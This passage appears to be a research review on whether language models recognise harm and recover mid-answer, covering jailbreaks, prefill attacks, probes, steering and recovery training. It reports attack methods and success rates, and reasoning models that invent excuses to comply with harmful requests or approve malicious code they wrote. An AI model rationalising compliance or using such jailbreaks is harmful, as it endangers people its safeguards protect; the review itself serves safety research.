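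Repeated checking could also produce part of this drop. The software inserted a header every 25 tokens, and one refusal was enough to defeat the attack. If a model had an independent 10% chance of refusing the disguised request at each header, 20 headers would catch 88% of attacks even if the model ignored its own answer. To separate the two effects, one could insert the same number of headers into a harmless answer to the same disguised request. This would fill the missing cell of the two-by-two test for an untrained model and take little computing.

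### What "innate" can mean

Every model in these experiments had already been through safety training, or at least assistant training. The results therefore support calling the recognition "innate" in the sense that it existed before recovery training, but they don't show that it existed before safety training.

Header insertion depended heavily on that earlier training, and Zhang and colleagues likewise report that stronger safety training makes it more reliable. This is what one would expect if the header works by returning the model to the place where it learned to refuse. A 2025 paper by Leong and colleagues, cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), takes a similar view. According to its title, safety mechanisms "tend to be anchored in the template region", meaning the fixed tokens around each message.

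Mistral's Ministral-8B is an exception to the good results. The same four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time against the unaided model, 60% with header insertion, 35% when the software asked the model about its answers, and 2% with the probe. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap, with success rates of 31.5% for header insertion, 62.5% for asking and 5% for the probe. In both models, harm was much easier to detect with the probe than to get the model to act on or report.

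Zhang and colleagues go too far in taking the probe's success on such models as evidence of a strong innate sense of safety. They fitted each probe to about 600,000 internal states, labelled by whether they came from harmful answers. The labels supplied the distinction between harmful and harmless, so the model only had to represent something that differed between the two groups. Ministral might represent in detail what its answer is about without classing it as harmful.

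The difference might even be one of style. The harmful answers in the probe's training data came from the same jailbroken GPT model that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless ones came from other collections. Two of the published examples open with "Absolutely, here is" and promise exhaustive detail. A probe could learn to detect that model's style. Style can't fully explain the results, because the probe also caught answers that the attacked models had written themselves, but this possibility makes the near-perfect scores on prefills less impressive.

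Asking models without safety training to judge their own answers comes closer to testing whether they recognise harm innately in the stronger sense. The idea of having a model examine its own responses goes back at least to *LLM Self Defense* (2023). In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied it to base models. Their software repeatedly prompted the model to classify its partial answer as harmful or harmless, rewound after a "harmful" verdict and searched for a better continuation. This raised the share of harmless answers from the original LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97%.

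Larger models gave much more accurate verdicts. Measured against GPT-4's judgments, accuracy was 52% for LLaMA-2 7B, which is close to guessing between two options, 61% for the 13B version and 98% for the 70B one. Qi and colleagues used the assistant version of LLaMA-2 7B for recovery training. That version did much better in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where asking it about its answers cut average jailbreak success from 47% to 2%. Assistant training may have taught the model to recognise harm, or only to answer multiple-choice questions.

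The format of the question seems to matter, and *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) used a simpler one. It paused the model every 32 tokens and gave it a sentence about the generated text to complete. The software compared the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word, and went back to the last safe point if "harmful" was more likely. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this cut unsafe answers on one test set from 89% to about 5%. On seven other test sets, between 1% and 27% of answers were still unsafe.

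So a fairly small base model can produce useful judgements about harm, although Llama-3.1 is also newer than LLaMA-2. A single check lowered the figure from 89% to 14%, which suggests that the model often didn't need to read much of its answer. Because the software did the rewinding, the experiment shows that the model could use information about harm to complete a sentence, but not that this information would ever have made it stop.

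Phan and colleagues point out that their method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. A jailbreak that hides requests inside computer code still succeeded 60% of the time against the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B, down from 96%. It is still plausible that disguises like this work because the model doesn't recognise the harm.

### Judging one's own words

In the prefill tests, a model judges text that a different model wrote, which probably makes self-judgment look better than it is. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. When an action appeared in their own turn, the models tended to rate it as safer, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction.

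The bias was strongest when the model had written the text itself, and often disappeared when another model had. Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference. A test on prefilled answers could therefore miss most of this bias. The jailbreak results are reassuring, since Gemma and Llama-3.1 flagged nearly all the harmful answers they had written. But those answers were blatantly harmful, and the software queried the model about each one many times.

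Models show the same split with ordinary mistakes, which they correct more often in a user's text than in their own. For *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's answer. A model might correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3 but leave the same statement uncorrected in its own answer. Across 14 models not specially trained to reason, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer.

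Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap with no training. Fine-tuning one of the models on 5,306 examples that included corrections closed 76%. "Wait" isn't part of the assistant header and has no special connection with refusals, so its success suggests that a model can have a link between noticing a problem and changing course mid-answer, and that an ordinary word can activate it. This result doesn't show whether the same word would stop a harmful answer after 500 tokens, because correcting a sum doesn't require the model to abandon the user's request.

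Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest, whether in a user's message or in their own output. Planted errors can therefore show that models have recognition they don't use, but they don't reliably show how often this explains real failures. Harmful prefills have the same limitation, because a model that can recognise a bomb recipe pasted into its answer as harmful may still fail to recognise the subtler harms that it writes unprompted.

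## Recognition and recovery in models that reason in writing

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so researchers can check whether it called something harmful before it stopped or went ahead. Much of this research uses DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1. They are small and have weak safeguards, so researchers can infer little from their failure rates about the leading commercial models.

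### Identifying a bad line of thought and leaving it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave R1-Distill models 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They paired the questions with four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution. In one test, the model had to say whether the reasoning was helpful. In the other, the researchers placed the same text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

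The large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but when the same text was in their own reasoning, they mostly carried on with it. Across all the kinds of unhelpful reasoning, the largest loss was 92% of a model's original accuracy.

Larger models were better at identifying the problem but often worse at recovering from it. After being given the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, which had ten times as many parameters. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. If poor recognition were causing these failures, the models that were better at identifying the problem should also have been better at recovering.

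In 29 of the 30 failures that the researchers read, the 70-billion-parameter model paused at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked a step within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after wrong solutions and full solutions to altered questions, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Even after the larger gains, models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Tsui's "Wait" had worked much better on single planted errors.

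The identification test was easier in one important way, because it had the model check whether the reasoning had solved the given question or a different one. A model in the middle of a solution may never make that comparison.

Only one of the experiments involved harm. Yang, Lee and colleagues asked a harmless question, then inserted a harmful question into the model's reasoning along with an argument for answering it. The smallest model in each family gave the fewest harmful answers. These models were also the most likely to return to the harmless question and answer it, but they could do that without recognising the inserted question as harmful. When the attack came in the user's message instead, the larger R1-Distill models resisted it better than the smaller ones.

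### Reasoning that lowers the perceived harm

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models can reason their way into complying with a harmful request even when the user makes no attempt to jailbreak them. They studied safety-trained models that developers had trained further to reason about mathematics, science or programming. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, the reasoning contained an excuse for complying. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed, with no basis in the request, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

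Self-jailbreaking looks like a clear case of a model recognising that a request is harmful and complying anyway. In more than 85% of cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5 picked out the excuses, and its instructions defined an excuse as a sentence in which the model clearly understands the harm and rationalises helping anyway, so some stated awareness is built into the definition. Every request in the classification test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

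Yong and Bach concentrated on s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on just 1,000 reasoning examples. They found one direction in its activations for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness, and tracked both through the reasoning. Across 102 cases, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, neither score changed by more than 0.2 on average.

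The model's recognition of harm weakened before it began its answer. If it had simply known about the harm and not acted on it, that recognition should have stayed steady while it complied. When Yong and Bach strengthened the harm direction just after an excuse, the model refused more often the more they strengthened it. So recognising harm could still make this model turn back partway through its reasoning, and at least part of its failure to refuse came from the weakened recognition.

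The rest of the failure fits "knows but does not act" better. The compliance score was already strongly positive at the last token of the request, before the model had started reasoning, whereas in the original Qwen it was strongly negative. Reasoning training had made the model more willing to help, regardless of what it then wrote in its reasoning.

The harm score is also uncertain. Yong and Bach derived the direction by instructing a model to classify requests as safe or unsafe, so it may track the verdict the model is about to give rather than a judgment about harm. s1.1-7B initially registered the requests as very harmful when the score was computed one way and as safe when it was computed another way. In the example where they compared the two methods, the score fell after the model's excuses with both.

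Mixing 50 examples of safety reasoning into the 1,000 training examples cut attack success on the 313 requests from 80.2% to 4.9%. In each of the 50, the reasoning recalls a usage policy, explains how the request violates it and ends in a refusal.

Yong and Bach went back to the original Qwen and repeated the reasoning training with the 50 examples included, rather than repairing the finished s1.1-7B. The examples therefore prevented a loss of safety, though Yong and Bach describe this as restoring it, and Qwen's earlier safety training had already taught it to refuse. The excuses still appeared in about 37% of the new model's safe outputs, but its compliance score fell, so the examples seem to have worked largely by making the model less ready to comply. A few dozen examples can apparently do that without improving the model's recognition of harm.

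### Where the refusal signal drops

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's internal states, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safeguards, including R1-Distill, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

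They traced the drop to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. This supports the idea of latent recognition, because the models could already refuse but something was suppressing the refusal.

Repairing the models took little data. From 40,000 safety examples, Yin and colleagues chose the 700 with the largest drop in the refusal score. Fine-tuning on these cut attack success on one test set from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7-billion one. Training on all 40,000 cut the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. Their main comparison doesn't include 700 examples picked at random, so the results don't show how much the selection helped.

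The probe may have detected harmful topics rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. A high score would then mean only that harm was readable during the reasoning, which would fit the pattern in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. Switching off the heads provides stronger evidence because it changes the model's answers.

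Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the start of the reasoning instead of the end, in some of the same models. They took their refusal signal from attention heads in ordinary assistant models built on the same base, then tracked it in R1-Distill. The signal held up fairly well while the model read a harmful request, then fell at the first token the model wrote, though much less sharply in the 7-billion-parameter model. That token was usually "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. The two accounts conflict if both signals measure refusal, but they are easier to reconcile if Yin and colleagues' probe was partly detecting harm.

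Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers then froze the weights and trained an artificial token to go in the same place, which lowered the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's request didn't help.

The artificial token also increased errors on a test of needless refusal, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the larger model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the smaller. It protected less well against jailbreaks. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may change whether the model judges the request harmful. If so, a stronger push to refuse would come too late, after the model had already misjudged the request.

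Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, intervened after models that accept both images and text had begun reasoning. A separate safety model scored each reasoning step, and software inserted "Wait, think safely" when a step was unsafe. This cut the attack success rate against one model from 69% to 6%, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

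Asking the model to reconsider with "Wait, think again" did not work. The phrase that worked specified what to consider, and the separate safety model had already detected the problem. As with an inserted header, the cue may have prompted a judgment that the model had not yet made.

Ghosal and colleagues also let the models try up to 20 alternative next steps without the phrase, and even the best stayed below their safety threshold. Safe continuations must have been uncommon, but they may still have been possible, because if a safe step had a 1% chance of appearing, 20 attempts would fail to produce one 82% of the time.

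### Training on the model's own unsafe reasoning

Most recovery training uses harmful text from another source, which may not resemble what the model would write itself. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained three models on their own failures, using 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. During training, a separate classifier found the token at which a model's reasoning turned unsafe. The software saved the reasoning up to that point and later had the model continue from there 16 times. The model saw no examples of recovery. It earned a reward when its final answer was safe and, for harmless prompts, also not a refusal.

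This method learns from a set of 16 attempts only if some succeed and others fail, so a model that never recovered would learn nothing from its saved failures. Before training, the models gave a safe answer after their own unsafe reasoning about 3% to 18% of the time. At a rate of 10%, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 81% of the time. This looks like what Li and Liu call tail reweighting, where training makes a rare response common.

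The next table gives the share of safe answers each model produced when it had to continue from its own unsafe reasoning. The comparison models were trained on the same prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which they always reasoned from the beginning.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning supplied | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50 tokens | 13.7% | 31.3% | 74.8% |
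| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All of it | 8.4% | 11.5% | 39.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50 tokens | 17.9% | 52.8% | 82.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All of it | 13.0% | 22.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 tokens | 7.5% | 56.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | All of it | 2.8% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Practice at recovering clearly helped beyond teaching which requests to refuse. In Qwen3-8B, recovery also remained strong as the unsafe reasoning got longer, so the steep decline seen in earlier recovery training isn't inevitable. Recovery did decline in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even though the saved failures came from wherever its reasoning had gone wrong.

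The harmful prompts in training were direct requests, but the training also helped against other kinds of attack. Qwen3-8B's rate of safe answers to one set of disguised requests rose from 56.0% to 95.1%, compared with 82.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its rate on expert-written attacks about national security and public safety rose from 48.9% to 77.2%. All three models still answered over 96% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, so they weren't simply refusing more requests of every kind.

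Transfer was much weaker when the harm was hard to see. One attack supplies reasoning that plays down the severity of a request and introduces the harmful aim gradually. The two R1-Distill models never gave a safe answer to it before training, and did so only 23.5% and 37% of the time afterwards. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) similarly reports that models were safe on average 100% of the time when a short context stated the harmful request outright, but only 52% to 60% when they had to piece it together. Those figures don't show whether the models had worked out the harmful aim before they complied.

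Self-ReSET does not remove the earlier confound, because a model can earn the full reward on a harmful prompt by judging only the request. The published example fits this. A model reasoning about how to deceive a breathalyser starts to suppose that the user is a student, then backtracks after writing that "the phrasing seems more like a trick question", which is a judgment about the user's wording.

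Without such training, models seldom seem to recover. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored the harmfulness of both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning rarely became harmful, but when it did, the answer tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that the models cannot backtrack. But reasoning may become harmful mainly when a model has missed the harm in a request, and so would have no reason to backtrack.

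The researchers also trained a small model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning and then give a safe answer, with a separate reward for each. When they inserted harmful reasoning, its answers scored 0.90 for safety on one test set, compared with 0.61 for Qwen3-1.7B. But a version rewarded only for safe answers scored 0.87, so training the model to explore harmful ideas added little on this test.

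### How far the written reasoning can settle the question

Written reasoning affects the answer, since inserting a few words can turn compliance into refusal, but it may still misstate what caused the answer. Yin and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this as their reason for using probes, and Kim and Kumar argue that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model was going to give anyway. In s1.1-7B, the lean towards compliance came before any excuse, so "Maybe the user is just curious" could have resulted from that lean as well as strengthened it. Similarly, a statement that a request is illegal could be a stock remark that doesn't affect the decision, and a model might recognise harm without mentioning it.

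For plainly harmful requests, the experiments that changed the models' behaviour suggest that the models could already recognise harm before recovery training. They sometimes recovered without that training, and a single word, a stronger harm direction or the removal of a few attention heads made them refuse much more often. Part of what training adds may still be a new or stronger link between recognising harm and acting on it, because being able to identify a problem when asked did little to help models abandon it. Where the harmful request is still in the context, the models may also be recovering out of habit.

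Self-jailbreaking doesn't fully fit any of the four explanations, which treat recognition as either present or absent. In s1.1-7B, recognition seemed to weaken over a few sentences, so a model could recognise harm when it read the request but no longer do so when it began its answer. The new-recognition hypothesis is still open for well-disguised harms, since most of those attacks still succeeded even with Self-ReSET.

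## What internal states show while a model complies

A model's activations are closer to the source of its behaviour than its written reasoning is. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used activations to measure harm and refusal separately in models complying with harmful requests. The new-link hypothesis predicts that the harm signal is present during compliance but has little effect on what the model writes next.

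### Finding a direction and testing it

To find a harm direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at the same layer and token position each time. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of the difference gives $v$ a length of 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the harm direction is (1, 0), and the first number is the harm signal. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the direction usually involves many of them.

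Researchers often compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

A strong signal along $v$ shows only that harm is readable. Steering tests whether the model uses the signal, by changing an activation $h$ while the model runs:

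$$h' = h+\alpha v \quad\text{(add)}\qquad\qquad h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v \quad\text{(remove)}$$

If adding the harm direction makes a model refuse a request for a cake recipe, something along that direction can influence refusal. But a large scaling factor $\alpha$ can push the activations into a state that never occurs naturally, so a good test also adds a random direction of the same size for comparison.

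### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model might stop refusing a request if they deleted the fixed tokens after the user's message. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the model's mistakes were the useful cases for telling them apart. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last fixed token, their activations were close to those of harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second. Activations therefore seem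 to group by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's coming response at the second.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions do different things.

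To separate the effects of the harm and refusal directions, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

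The bomb request gives better evidence about refusal than the cake request. The refusal direction favours negative wording, so the model would have kept answering "No" for the cake however the direction affected its judgment. For the bomb, the direction made the model deny that the request was harmful, which is hard to explain if the direction also raises perceived harm.

These experiments show that the model uses its recognition of harm, since changing the harm signal changes its answers about harm. They also give some evidence that the model acts on that recognition, because a stronger harm signal produced refusals. Both results concern harm in the user's request.

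Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but that the harm signal stayed high for some of them. They also built a detector from the harm signal. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. In the quarter it missed, the model may not have registered the harm.

In a further experiment, fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests reversed their behaviour but left the internal harm signal largely unchanged. This is roughly recovery training in reverse, and it shows that training can change whether a model refuses without much change in whether it registers harm. Recovery training could plausibly work the same way, by changing the response and leaving recognition alone.

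### Whether a stronger harm signal leads to refusal

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, argue that recognition and refusal are independent in a model's later layers. To get a recognition direction free of refusal, they switched off the attention heads that refusal depends on, then trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in the altered model. To get the refusal direction, they measured how switching off the heads changed the activations for harmful requests, and used the corresponding change for harmless requests to cancel out effects unrelated to refusal.

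In one experiment, researchers kept the heads that produce refusals switched off and amplified the recognition direction at strengths from 1 to 20. The model's text became steadily more toxic, and its refusal rate stayed at 0%. The result shows that recognition has no route to refusal except through those heads, but leaves open whether it triggers refusal in an intact model.

It usually did in two of the three intact models. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half asking for stories and half for instructions, and added the recognition direction while the models answered.

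| Model | Answers that took the prompt in a harmful sense | Of those, refusals | Of those, dark or harmful content with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Mistral and Qwen therefore show that they recognise harm and act on it. Llama seems to fit the paper's title, but its result may be due more to the prompts. In one example, a peaceful description of water turned into a scene that smelled of burning trash. A model has no reason to refuse to write a grim story, and in the published examples Llama did respond defensively when the prompt asked for instructions.

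*Refusal Reads Only a Slice* examines what information refusal depends on. It uses pairs of requests with similar wording but different intentions, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. The experiment copies part of the model's internal state from one request to the other, then measures how much this changes the refusal signal and a separate signal for moral judgment.

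In OLMo-3-7B, copying only the harm direction reproduced about 33% of the full effect on refusal. Copying 16 directions that carry broader moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgment. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and little on its other representations of right and wrong. The direct comparison between refusal and judgment is statistically uncertain because it used only 42 pairs.

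The pattern did not hold in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, about the same as for judgment, and harm alone reproduced 59%. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to be sure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B seemed to resemble OLMo, but the only evidence was correlations.

The same paper casts some doubt on the steering results, which may not hold from one model family to another. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgments. An early test on Llama-3.1-8B reversed 23%, but a repeat with matched strengths and a random direction for comparison reversed none.

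In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) appear to have directly counted cases where a model recognised harm but complied anyway. They trained a probe at each layer of a Llama-3-8B system to detect harmful requests. At layer 16, the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.946, meaning it would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. By layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score and still led to a harmful answer.

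This 31% is probably not the rate for an ordinary Llama model. The study concerns systems that skip some layers to save computation, and the count seems to come from one of them. Skipping layers made the model much less safe, with harmful answers rising from 8.3% to 41.7% on one set of jailbreak prompts. Also, a positive danger score shows only that harm can be read from the model's internal states.

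The interventions are more informative about where refusal comes from. Running every layer while the system processed the request cut harmful answers on the jailbreak prompts from 41.7% to 9.6%, whereas doing so only while it wrote the answer cut them to 36.4%. So most of the lost protection came from computation before the answer begins, as one would expect if safety training acts mainly there.

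Li and Harris also changed one later layer at a time, skipping it if the system had run it and running it if not. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. A single later layer can therefore decide the outcome after harm has become readable, but it rarely does.

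### Harm signals during the answer

All of these measurements come from the request. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harm and refusal in the answer as well, which is where the dispute about recovery training lies. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of an answer and computed two more directions, each scaled to length 1:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}}\propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\qquad\qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}}\propto \bar h_{\text{refusing}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

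Each $\bar h$ is the average for one kind of answer. To make the models write harmful answers, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the models' activations. The refusals and the harmful answers both followed harmful requests, so much of the request's influence cancels out of the refusal direction. It does not cancel out of the harm direction, because the harmless answers followed harmless requests.

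They then tried three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the signals in the cases where the jailbreak succeeded.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal, request | Refusal signal, request | Harm signal, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewording | Below that of harmless requests | Raised | High |
| Disguise as computer code | About as low as for harmless requests | About as low as for harmless requests | Moderate |

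The second row is the most useful for telling whether a harm signal comes from the request or the continuation. A signal that is absent from the request but appears in the answer is unlikely to be left over from the request, so it is good evidence that harm can be detected in what the model itself is writing.

The table also contains evidence that models sometimes comply without first recognising harm. Two of the three jailbreaks suppressed the harm signal in the request, so the model may have begun to comply because it had not registered any harm. With requests disguised as code, the signal was fairly weak even in the answer. Chua and colleagues accept that some attacks might erase recognition entirely.

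The measurements establish only the first grade of recognition, although the researchers describe the model as knowing what it is producing. Showing that the model uses the signal would require steering along the answer's harm direction and checking whether the model's judgments or behaviour changed. The researchers also took each reading at the token where the signal was strongest for that kind of answer, so the readings do not show how steady the signal is. A signal in the first 32 tokens also does not show what happens later, since Zhang and colleagues found that harm became harder to detect at the last written token as answers grew longer.

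The refusal signal was strong in these answers too, although the model still complied. Chua and colleagues suggest that this signal comes too late to stop the model from complying. The signal may instead be a poor measure of how strongly the model is pushed towards refusing. In the Qwen model they tested, the cosine between the answer's harm and refusal directions was 0.69 in a late layer, compared with 0.27 in Llama. A rise in either signal in Qwen would therefore partly show up as a rise in the other.

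*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applies the same idea to prefills. It concludes that the model represents the harm fully and identically under a prefill, and that the attack instead defeats a "gate" at the start of the response that turns this representation into a refusal. Part of this result is guaranteed, because these models process each token without seeing later ones, so a prefill cannot alter any measurement taken at the request. A more informative finding is that adding the refusal direction restored refusals non-selectively. This is a warning about steering in general, because a direction can track refusal well without producing it selectively.

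### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Chua and colleagues then trained models to connect the two signals, which makes *HARC* the most direct test so far of the new-link hypothesis. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ be the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful request, training minimises

$$L=\max(0,\;0.5-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\;0.5-p_{\text{refusal}})$$

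Each term falls to zero once its signal reaches 0.5. For harmless requests, the training penalises both signals whenever they rise above zero. The same losses apply to the directions in the answer. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original behaviour on harmless ones.

The models became much more resistant to four kinds of jailbreak. Llama's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.09, and Qwen's fell from 0.63 to 0.13. Versions trained with only some of the terms show how much the coupling contributed. The scores below cover three of the jailbreaks, and the last column gives results for harmless requests that sound alarming.

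| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% |
| Refusals only | 0.18 | 23.9% |
| Refusals, while preserving harmless behaviour | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| The same, plus coupling in the request | 0.12 | 3.9% |
| The same, plus coupling in the answer | 0.11 | 7.8% |
| The same, plus coupling in both | 0.12 | 3.5% |

About 70% of Llama's improvement and about half of Qwen's came without any coupling. Coupling then roughly halved what remained, usually with fewer needless refusals. This is what we would expect if the models already had useful information about harm but did not fully use it when refusing.

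The test is still imperfect because the loss raises the harm and refusal signals separately, without requiring one to follow the other. Training may therefore strengthen recognition as well as connect it to refusal. A cleaner version would leave the harm signal unchanged and train only the refusal signal to track it. The reported attacks also all work through the user's request, so a prefill test would be needed to see whether a coupled model breaks off a harmful answer that has already begun.

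Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to defend against, with a score of 0.29 for Llama after the full training. Chua and colleagues argue that these requests produce almost no harm signal, so the loss has little to amplify and its gradient nearly vanishes. This would fit the view that coupling can only build on existing recognition, but a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, so the gradient should be largest there. The training data also contained none of the disguised test prompts. The failure might therefore mean that the model had no recognition to build on, or only that it was not trained on requests like these.

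*HARC* also used 4,000 updates, compared with about 160 for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. It therefore shows that a link can be trained, but not that a little training is enough. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples broke the link and returned Llama to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training.

### When wording passes for harm

Every result that relies on a harm signal depends on that signal tracking harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for probes that detect harmful requests in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the data sets used to train them, but did far worse on other collections of harmful requests. The accuracy of one Llama-3.1-8B probe fell from 99.5% to 29.0%, and a probe for the largest Gemma model identified none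 of the harmful requests in a new collection.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model's activations, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original data sets. High accuracy on a familiar data set is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a concept of harm.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe of Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of one cleaned set correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing words such as "kill", as in killing a Python process.

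Yet when asked to classify requests as safe or unsafe, the models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate. The models could use information about harm that the probes had failed to find. The probes may instead have learned the style of each collection, as the probes at re-inserted headers could also have done.

This problem affects some of the directions described above. *HARC* computed its directions in the request from 300 harmful requests in one public collection and 300 harmless ones in another. The difference between their averages includes any consistent difference in style, which could produce a false harm signal or hide a real one. For example, a jailbreak that rewords a request may score low on harm because the new wording no longer resembles the blunt commands in the harmful collection. The same doubt therefore applies to the evidence that some jailbreaks suppress recognition and to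 the evidence that others leave it intact.

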